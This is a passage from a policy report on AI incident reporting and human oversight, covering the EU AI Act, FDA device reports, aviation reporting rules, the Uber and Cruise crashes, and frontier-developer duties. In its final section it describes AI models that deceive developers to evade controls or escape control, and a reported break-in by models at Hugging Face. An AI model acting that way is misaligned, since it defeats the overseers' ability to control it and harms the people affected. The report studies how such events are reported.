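| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in connected products | All four harms |

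The table lists no equivalent sector law for hiring, so the provider of the interview tool would have to report all four harms. If someone stole the applicants' recordings, the employer would probably have to notify the data protection authority too. A biased score alone is not a personal data breach, because the GDPR defines such a breach as a failure of security.

The reporting duty is less clear for infrastructure. Article 73 narrows it for *providers* that already report under another law. A power company usually has to report under NIS2, but the firm that sold it the AI may not have to. If the power company reports a failure as a cybersecurity incident and the AI firm reports nothing under the AI Act, the AI regulator may not learn which product failed.

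The draft is unclear on whether providers must report infrastructure disruptions under the AI Act. According to one passage, providers should treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident under the Act if a customer has reported it under NIS2. According to a later passage, the Act's reporting duty for infrastructure AI covers only fundamental rights. If the later passage is right, the two-day limit for reporting infrastructure disruption would rarely apply.

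New laws have already made parts of the draft out of date. It lists machinery among the products whose providers must report under Article 73, but in July 2026 the EU moved machinery to the group of products governed mainly by their own rules. According to Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software* (2026), the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and require a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The Commission has promised to explain later how these duties fit together. A separate package would amend the GDPR and NIS2, but White & Case reported in August 2026 that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating it.

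Until the reporting rules are better aligned, an organisation can keep one record of each incident and copy from it into every report it owes, starting with the one due first. A bank might send its first IT report within a day, then add the information about discrimination needed under the AI Act once it has the figures.

### Exceptions for banks and police

Banks and other financial institutions that comply with internal governance duties under EU financial law don't need a separate monitoring process, because the Act treats them as fulfilling the "monitoring obligation" in Article 26(5). The Act doesn't specify whether this also covers the duties to report and suspend use, which are in the same paragraph. It seems better to assume it doesn't, because the exception mentions only monitoring and an outside provider wouldn't learn that its credit model is unfair through a bank's internal governance.

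The draft supports this in part. It gives the example of a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects loan applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. This remains a serious incident under the AI Act even if DORA covers the system's technical failures. A bank that sent all its AI problems to the IT incident team could miss it, because the software would be working as designed.

Under Article 26(5), police forces and other law enforcement authorities don't have to share sensitive operational data with providers or regulators, but they still have a duty to report. For example, a force whose face-matching system often misidentifies people from one ethnic group could report the error rates without naming suspects or cases.

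But the force itself will probably be the first to judge what is sensitive. Its own record of matches and arrests is the best evidence of such a pattern, and also the information it has the strongest reason to withhold. Article 72 contains the same exception for the provider's monitoring, so the provider may not be able to find the pattern on its own.

### From one employer's report to a correction for everyone

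Providers of high-risk AI systems must have a post-market monitoring system to collect and analyse data on how the AI system performs throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, they must use the data to check whether the AI system still meets the EU AI Act's requirements, and must set out their approach in a written plan. Monitoring is meant to help providers learn from experience and correct faults in time, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page.

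A provider with many customers can detect patterns that no single employer could. Suppose each employer scores 12 applicants with career breaks and 60 without in a month, and the tool lowers the first group's scores by four points on average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40 percent of the time. In pooled data from fifty such employers, chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a million.

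The provider needs comparable figures to do this. Article 72 says that deployers "may" provide data, and Article 26(5) asks them to inform the provider only "where relevant", so the details depend largely on the contract. For the interview tool, the employer could send these every month:

- the number of applicants the tool scored, and the software version
- the number of scores that overseers set aside, by reason
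- score gaps between groups, calculated in the same way by every customer
- the share of planted errors that overseers caught

Without the last figure, the provider could mistake inattentive oversight for a well-functioning tool. AESIA's guide on monitoring plans recommends continuous indicators with automated alerts, along with periodic accuracy tests. These would help the provider find faults that customers miss.

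Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If an authority finds under Article 79 that a risky system breaks the rules, it can order the same measures and give the provider at most 15 working days to comply. The provider must then correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, not just the one at the employer that complained.

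Neither Article 20 nor Article 73 clearly requires the provider to warn other customers while it is looking for the cause. In the dated example, the first employer stopped the tool on 8 March and the provider corrected it on 20 March. If the other 49 customers each scored 40 applicants a day, the tool produced almost 14,000 more scores in the seven full working days between those dates. An early warning to check applicants with career breaks would have let those employers delay their rejections.

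An update also changes only future scores. To help the women that employers have already rejected, the provider has to tell each customer which versions had the fault, when it began and how to find the affected applicants. The employers then have to reassess those applicants, which they can do only if they still have the logs.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has developed a voluntary framework with 29 criteria for describing AI incidents in the same way across countries and industries. It sets no deadlines. The Commission wants its own rules to match the framework wherever possible.

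The definitions differ in ways that affect what overseers would report. As quoted in the Commission's draft, the OECD distinguishes incidents that cause harm from serious incidents, and uses "hazard" for events that could cause harm. In the hiring case, the two sets of rules would compare as follows:

| Event | OECD category | Report under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter rescues four qualified women from the rejection list | Hazard | Not a serious incident; the employer may have to report a suspected risk |
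| One employer rejects six women because of the deduction | Incident, and possibly a serious one | A serious incident by the Act's wording, but perhaps not under the draft |
| The tool excludes women at many employers | Serious incident | Serious incident, possibly with a two-day limit |

For rights, the OECD's definition of a serious incident requires a serious violation of human rights or a serious breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. The AI Act leaves out "serious" here, so the draft's narrow interpretation brings the Act closer to the OECD's wording. For infrastructure, both definitions require a serious and irreversible disruption.

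The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which relies largely on news coverage. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to publish the reports that authorities receive. So an employer checking whether others have had trouble with its interview tool will probably find only the cases that reached the press, unless the provider or a regulator tells it about the rest.

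## What incident reporting in medicine and transport shows

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is too new to have a track record. Hospitals, airlines and driverless-car companies have had to report incidents for years, so their experience is the best available evidence on whether problems that front-line staff notice reach manufacturers and regulators.

### What American hospitals must report

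A US federal regulation, 21 CFR Part 803, requires hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient facilities to report certain harms involving medical devices. Doctors' offices are exempt. The main duties, as set out in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a page from the US Food and Drug Administration, are these:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
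| Hospital | A serious injury of the same kind | The manufacturer, or FDA if the hospital doesn't know who made the device | 10 working days |
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | FDA | 5 working days |

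A hospital doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Suppose a heart monitor fails to sound an alarm, but a nurse notices and reaches the patient in time. The manufacturer would have to report the failure to FDA if it knew, but it may never find out, because the hospital doesn't have to tell it. The AI Act is stricter because it requires a deployer to report a suspected risk before anyone is harmed.

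The American rule lists user error among the possible factors in a reportable event, whereas the European Commission's draft guidance on AI incidents would leave out some user errors.

### Where hospital reports go missing

In December 2015, the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals to see whether they followed the rule. It published its inspectors' written observations on 15 of them, according to RAPS (2016), a professional society for regulatory staff. Some hospitals had no written procedure for reporting device problems. KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths* lists well-known hospitals among those that failed to report deaths as required.

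The FDA had chosen these hospitals because earlier reports linked them to the spread of uterine cancer, so they don't represent hospitals in general. The Cancer Letter's *FDA Finds Lapses in Reporting of Patient Harm, Deaths* explains that power morcellation, a surgical technique, could spread undetected cancer. The surgeon might see nothing wrong during the operation and the patient might fall ill much later, so hospitals can easily fail to report this kind of harm, even with a ten-day deadline.

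Better figures exist for patient harm of all kinds. The inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals knew about harm events from October 2018 that its own reviewers had found in medical records. Its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that about half were missing from the hospitals' incident reports and other monitoring systems. TechTarget notes that the share missed was 49 percent, down from 86 percent in the inspector general's 2012 report.

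Hospitals also fail to report some of the events they record to outside bodies, even when rules require it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* looked at 94 events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported 5. If those proportions held for 100 harm events, hospitals would record 51, have to report about 8, and report about 3. The share of required reports that hospitals made is based on only 15 cases, so the true share could be quite different.

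According to OR Manager (2025), in 20 percent of the missing records, staff could not tell the harm apart from the patient's underlying condition. In 16 percent there was no protocol for reporting it, and in 8 percent staff believed that the hospital's systems should have flagged it. Recruiters in the hiring case have similar difficulties when they can't tell a wrong score from a weak interview, or when they assume that the technician's dashboard will catch the problem.

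Unwillingness to report seems to explain much less. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 surveys of health professionals on reporting problems with medical devices. About 94 percent agreed that reporting makes patients safer, and 45 percent had come across a device problem, but only 17 percent had ever reported one. Only 19 percent had attended training in reporting, and 42 percent didn't know that their country had a reporting programme. Eighteen of the surveys came from India and one from Saudi Arabia, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. They still suggest that persuading staff that reporting matters achieves little if their employer doesn't tell them where to send a report.

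Manufacturers also report late. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* summarises a study that found 71 percent of about 4.4 million first reports to the FDA arrived within 30 days. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could prevent much of the delay by dealing with a few companies.

Since 2018, some device manufacturers have been able to combine many events in one summary report. Alyssa Zhou of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues examined 6,308 of these reports, covering 159,503 events. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) states that 55 percent missed the 30-day deadline and 57 percent identified no problem with the device or its use. In 423 reports, the manufacturer entered "1" as the number of events, which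 hid 11,902 events. Summaries save work, but an analyst who counted reports instead of events would badly underestimate the problems with some devices.

### AI devices in the FDA's database

The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports there from 2010 to 2023 on 823 AI devices, an average of just over one per device.

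Most reports concern a few products. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounts for 319 reports and a home blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63 percent. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98 percent of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four largest product types account for 82 percent. Either way, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

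The number of reports doesn't show how dangerous a device is. The two manufacturers with high counts may be more conscientious about reporting, and many complaints about the glucose monitor were caused by mistakes such as using an expired test strip. A remote heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

The reports also lack basic information. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, 73 percent omit whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32 percent have no date. These gaps matter more for an AI tool than for a scalpel, because an AI tool can work well in one hospital and badly in another. The outcome category can also mislead. The database contains two reports of deaths, and neither gives any reason to blame the device.

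Readers of incident reports often cannot tell whether AI contributed to the problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. In 108 of them (25 percent), the problem might have involved the AI, and another 148 (34.5 percent) contained too little information to decide. For example, a reader could not tell from the words "device failed" whether the fault was in the algorithm, the sensor or the screen.

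In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports for medical devices, and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found no report or notice for 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 with no report or notice.

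So a hospital that searched both sources before buying one of these 22 devices, half of those recalled, would have found no public warning. Ren and colleagues matched records by device and manufacturer names, so they may have missed some. Manufacturers can also find faults through their own tests or through complaints that never become official reports.

Even a large number of incident reports can't establish whether the AI is at fault. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years before its maker added AI in 2021. By then, the FDA had received eight reports about the system. Over the next four years, the agency received at least 100, and at least 10 people were injured, according to the reports. In some cases, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about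 where their instruments were inside a patient's head.

Reports per year increased roughly ninefold. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation didn't change. The FDA's database doesn't record how many operations took place, and publicity and lawsuits can prompt people to report more. The current owner told Reuters that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. Two patients who suffered strokes have sued, and the companies deny the allegations. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but that would require the number of operations and the logs from each one.

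### Why drift and bias rarely lead to a report

Part of the gap comes from the definition of a malfunction, which dates from a time when devices were mostly hardware. Babic and colleagues describe a tool that gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can call that a malfunction, because the tool also allowed a 20 percent chance of being healthy. But if it gives 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong. The reporting form misses this kind of fault because it covers single cases, and the fault can only be seen across the group.

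The same applies to drift. A tool built with data from patients in New York may be less accurate at a hospital in California because the two populations differ, but it doesn't break down on any particular day. A tool that works less well for one ethnic group can look accurate on average, and each wrong result resembles an ordinary diagnostic error.

Staff may also stop using a poor tool without reporting it. Babic and colleagues describe emergency doctors who stop looking at an AI system they find unhelpful. Their patients may be safer, but the manufacturer doesn't learn of the problem and the next hospital buys the same tool. A hospital could catch this by tracking how often staff open or follow a tool's output, and asking them why when the figure drops.

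Reports of near misses are scarce too. *From model failure to system harm* cites 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16 percent described actual harm and only 4 percent a near miss. Errors that staff catch in time are probably far more common than errors that hurt someone, so the database most likely contains only a small fraction of the near misses.

FDA planned to replace MAUDE in May 2026 with AEMS, its combined database for drugs, devices and food, which should make reports easier to search. That won't help with drift unless somebody has a reason to report it. FDA has also proposed approaches to monitoring generative AI devices after release, with comments open until 19 October 2026, according to TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*.

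### Confidential reporting and a new certificate

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published voluntary guidance in September 2025. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends that hospitals train staff for their role and the particular tool they use, and appoint someone with technical expertise to lead the use of AI. It covers administrative tools as well as medical devices, so it applies to scheduling and note-taking software that the FDA's rule may not cover.

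Under the guidance, hospitals should treat an unsafe recommendation, a biased output or a sharp fall in performance after an update like any other patient safety event. Staff should record it in the hospital's existing incident system, and the hospital should pass on the details, without names, to an independent body that looks for patterns across many hospitals. The hospital should also agree with each supplier on a channel for reporting local problems and receiving news of updates.

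According to the guidance, voluntary reporting avoids a regulatory burden that could hold back innovation. Hospitals have some reason to prefer this, but the inspector general's figures show that they often fail to make reports the law requires, so there is little reason to expect many voluntary ones. Confidentiality may ease doctors' fear of lawsuits, but it doesn't help them recognise when an AI tool has caused an error.

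The Coalition published detailed playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission launched a paid, voluntary certificate based on them in June. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, became the first to earn it. According to Healthcare Dive, the process took three weeks, though the network had been using its internal rules for four years. The certificate covers governance, data, bias, monitoring and training. 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment managers, points out that it doesn't certify individual AI products.

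Confidential reporting was one of the guidance's seven elements but isn't among the certificate's five headings. The Joint Commission may have included it under monitoring. If it did, a useful condition for the certificate would be that the hospital has received some reports about AI from staff.

In August 2026 ECRI (2026), a non-profit patient safety organisation, extended its network for reporting device problems to cover errors and near misses that may involve AI. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety and compliance. In the past year, 31 percent had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9 percent knew of an error that reached a patient or influenced care.

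Another 35 percent weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output. The respondents' job is to know about errors, so ordinary ward staff may be even less certain. The survey is small and ECRI doesn't describe how it chose the participants, but the result fits what the inspectors found in the veterans' hospitals, where the reporting form had no category for AI.

### From a pilot's report to the authority

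European aviation has compulsory reporting with much lower thresholds. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and certain other staff to report events that could pose a significant risk to safety. These include near collisions and smoke in the cabin, even if nobody was hurt.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
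| Report the event | The pilot, controller or engineer | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Pass the report to the authority | The airline or other organisation | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Send first results of the analysis | The organisation, if it finds a safety risk | 30 days after the person's report |
| Send final results | The organisation | As soon as available, and normally within three months |

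Suppose a controller notices on Monday at noon that the radar display showed an aircraft in the wrong place for ten seconds. The controller has until Thursday at noon to report it. If the report arrives on Wednesday at noon, the air traffic service has until Saturday at noon to tell the authority. The service must then work out why the display failed, decide what to change, and report the results.

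The main difference from the American device rule is the follow-up. After an organisation files a report, the authority expects an explanation and can ask for more. The organisation must also regularly tell its staff what it has learned and changed. People can report events that are not on the compulsory list, and the organisation has to analyse these too. National authorities send the reports to a central European database, which now holds well over a million of them.

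### Just culture in practice

Aviation staff often have to report their own mistakes. Regulation 376/2014 therefore bars employers from penalising them for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. The rule protects a controller who misreads a display after a long shift, but not one who switches off an alarm to watch a film.

Every organisation must consult staff representatives and then write down how it applies this rule. Staff can complain to a national body if their employer breaks it. The national database must not contain staff names. National criminal law still applies, so in some countries a prosecutor can bring charges even when the employer is not allowed to punish the person.

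Denmark offers the clearest sign that protecting people who report mistakes leads to more reports. In 2001 it passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and shielded them from punishment for most mistakes they reported. The air traffic service received about 15 reports the year before and more than 900 in the first year under the law. Flying did not become that much more dangerous in a year, so most of the increase must come from events that controllers would not have reported before.

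The law also made it an offence not to report, so the figures don't show the effect of protection separately from that of the new duty. An employer that copied only the duty might get far fewer reports than Denmark did, or reports that leave out the reporter's own part in the event.

The United States also gives pilots an incentive to report. If they report an inadvertent violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will normally waive the penalty. NASA, the space agency, collects the confidential reports on the regulator's behalf and removes names before sharing them. Pilots have less to fear from NASA because it can't suspend their licences. It has received more than two million reports from pilots and others since 1976.

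An employer that promises its recruiters similar protection should extend it to their managers, because a manager whose figures look worse after a report has a motive to discourage further reports.

### The safety driver and the company in the Uber crash

Safety drivers in self-driving test cars are closer to the overseers in this report, because they watch an AI system that mostly works. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

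The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents in the United States, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software repeatedly changed how it classified her, and it had not been designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The driver was looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact.

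The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers, and inadequate measures against the loss of attention that automation brings. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in late 2017. A camera filmed the driver, but Uber rarely checked the recordings, which could have shown which drivers were looking at their phones.

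Five days before the crash, an Uber operations manager also warned executives by email that the test cars were being damaged almost every other day and that some drivers had not been properly trained, the technology publication The Information reported that December. The email reached people with the power to stop the tests, but Uber had no dedicated safety manager at the time and no procedure that required anyone to answer such a warning within a set period.

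The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. This closely fits Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the NTSB's report documented the company's part. Without an independent investigator, the public account might have covered only the driver's phone use.

### What Cruise left out

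Cruise, a driverless car subsidiary of General Motors, knew exactly what had happened in a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In meetings with officials, Cruise staff relied on a video to show this and did not mention it aloud, and a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among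 other things.

The California department later said that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It then asked Cruise for the full video and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. The fines came later:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, 2024 | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
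| US Department of Justice, November 2024 | $500,000 | A false report to influence a federal investigation |

The fines total about $2.1 million. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it ended the company's driverless service in its most important market. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

More training for front-line staff would not have prevented this failure, because the observation had already reached the top of the company. Several authorities had received accounts, and comparing them exposed the failure. The AI Act gives regulators a similar chance to notice gaps in a provider's account, because they also hear from deployers.

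### Crash reports and remote staff

NHTSA could fine Cruise because a federal order from 2021 requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update after ten days. An amendment in June 2025 extended the one-day limit to five days and let companies report most minor crashes monthly. Companies now have time to watch the whole video before reporting, so a report as incomplete as Cruise's would be harder to excuse.

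The order applies only after a crash. In 2025, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, faced complaints about an error that hadn't caused one. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded its cars passing stopped buses about 20 times, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district complained, NHTSA asked Waymo for information, and in December the company announced a software recall. The people who noticed the pattern neither worked for Waymo nor rode in its cars, but they had cameras on every bus and could compare the recordings.

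California also requires companies that test cars without a driver inside to train their remote operators and make sure they hold the right driving licence. These companies have long had to report to the state, within ten days, any test collision that causes injury or damage. From July 2026, a 2024 law lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and requires companies to keep an emergency phone line staffed at all times.

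The federal order sets no such standards for remote staff. It collects facts about the crash, so a regulator may learn that a car hit a cyclist but not that one person was watching 30 cars at the time. Investigators in the Uber case needed this kind of detail to explain why nobody intervened. A form with a field for the overseer's workload would give regulators that information in every case.

### Which features go with more and better reports

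A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee reports. American hospitals had a duty in all 15 of the inspector general's cases, and Cruise had one too. Reporting seems to work better where the people who report are also protected and the threshold for reporting is low, as in aviation. But these industries differ in so many other ways that Denmark's before-and-after figures are the only real test of a change in the rules.

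The threshold for reporting probably matters almost as much as the protection for staff who report. A pilot who has to report near collisions gets into the habit of reporting. A nurse who only has to report deaths and serious injuries may need the procedure once in ten years and forget it exists. But a low threshold also produces more reports, and an organisation that receives 900 instead of 15 needs more people to read and answer them.

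The quality of a report depends heavily on what the form collects automatically. A busy nurse will leave fields blank, but software can fill in the time, version and location. If FDA's form had done this, it would have avoided nearly all the missing dates and places that Babic and colleagues counted. It is harder to determine whether the AI contributed, and someone with access to the logs usually has to do that later.

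Reports also need to be checked against another source. Bus cameras, a second regulator and a review of medical records each revealed events that the official reports had missed or left out. An employer can use the planted errors and random samples from its own monitoring for this check.

### Why hiring and credit are harder

Staff in aviation and medicine can notice their own errors, an advantage that no procedure can supply. A pilot knows when they have nearly hit another aircraft, and a surgeon knows when they have punctured an artery. But a recruiter cannot tell a wrongly rejected applicant from a rightly rejected one, and usually the applicant cannot either.

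Lending has a further difficulty, because a bank can see when a customer it accepted fails to repay but never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. Its records therefore show the errors that cost it money but not the errors that harm applicants. A loan officer who reports every visible mistake will mostly report loans that the model should have refused, and the provider may respond by making the model stricter.

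Small differences in how a system treats two groups are also hard to detect without many cases. Suppose a credit model refuses 30 percent of applicants from one group and, because of a fault, 32 percent of equally creditworthy applicants from another. The bank would need about 8,400 applicants in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance. By then the model would have wrongly refused about 170 people. A loan officer who handles 1,000 applications a year has no realistic chance of noticing the gap.

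The staff also have less at stake than pilots or doctors. Pilots are on board the aircraft they report on, and doctors meet the patients they have harmed, but a recruiter rarely hears from a rejected applicant again. Recruiters may therefore have little reason to report problems, even when they are protected from blame.

A scheme for hiring and credit could still borrow aviation's deadlines, feedback and protection for staff, but it would need a different trigger. Babic and colleagues propose that makers of AI medical devices send FDA an update every three months if they have changed the training data or the conditions of use, along with checks on whether similar patients get similar results. A provider of hiring tools could likewise report error rates and score gaps by group, whether or not anyone had complained. Recruiters' reports would then be one source among several, most useful for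 faults that nobody had thought to measure.

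## How developers of the most capable models staff oversight and report incidents

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use their own AI models, often months before any customer can. At that stage, no separate deployer can notice a fault and report it, so the company's own staff watch the model, judge how serious a problem is and decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. The EU and California have introduced rules for these companies since 2025.

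### Roles and deadlines in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It treats the most capable ones as a systemic risk, meaning they could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must reduce this risk and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a provider can do this.

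The Code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but a provider that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta declined. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The July 2026 delay for high-risk systems did not change either date.

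Commitment 8 of the Code requires a provider to divide four responsibilities among its board, executives and staff. The right-hand column shows an arrangement that is sufficient under the Code.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development |
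| Support and monitoring | Helping with that work and checking it | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | The head of internal audit or an outside assessor |

The Code assigns monitoring to an executive without a release deadline, because a head of research who has promised a new model by the end of the month has a reason to dismiss an odd test result.

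The provider must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. Under the Code, signs of such a culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and people actively using internal reporting channels, so a year without any reports would be a cause for concern.

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The provider has to look for them in places such as police reports, news coverage and research papers, and make it easy for customers and users to report them. The deadline for its first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

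| Harm to which the model contributed | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time limits resemble those in Article 73 for high-risk systems, with an extra one for cybersecurity. They run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved, which leaves less room to argue over whose knowledge counts. The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

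*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, says that the Commission does not regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but that nobody knows yet whether this will hold in practice.

### California's SB 53

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

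- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
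- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also explains. The urgent report goes to whichever authority can respond, such as the police. Under the text adopted by the California Legislature, a report to the state must include the incident's date, a brief description, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

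These thresholds are much higher than the EU's. If a model broke into a company's database and copied its customer records, the Code could require a report within five days, but SB 53 would probably not require one unless someone was hurt.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* gives the interval as three months. The state can therefore learn about a model before its release, but the public mostly can't, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year.

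SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Staff can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

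The channel is for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher who reads alerts would qualify, but an engineer on another team who noticed the same problem might not. A contractor would not qualify, whereas EU whistleblower protection covers a deployer's contractors.

California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling a break-in by its models at the AI platform Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If most of these incidents hurt nobody, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report them.

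Congress could still override parts of the law. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked draft bill that would replace significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. Anthropic had shared the draft with Congress.

### Who does the work at four companies

The roles below come from the four companies' published policies for managing severe risks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. The roles are as the companies described them in 2025, except for Anthropic's decision-makers.

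| Company | Who decides | How staff can raise concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors | Anonymously to a responsible scaling officer, or to the board if the concern is about that officer |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee supervises | Through a company-wide policy on raising concerns |
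| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, including one on the safety of highly capable AI | The framework names no channel |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates; internal audit and the board supervise | Through existing company channels, anonymously if they wish |

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The new version's most important commitments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, include regular risk reports and points at which executives, the board and the Trust can veto a major advance. But he reads the policy as a plan that the company can change at any time.

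These frameworks describe who decides whether to release a model in far more detail than who reads alerts overnight. They don't specify how many people are on duty, how quickly someone must respond, or what an ordinary employee must escalate. By comparison, the role sheet for the interview tool would list whom a recruiter should contact and when to expect an answer.

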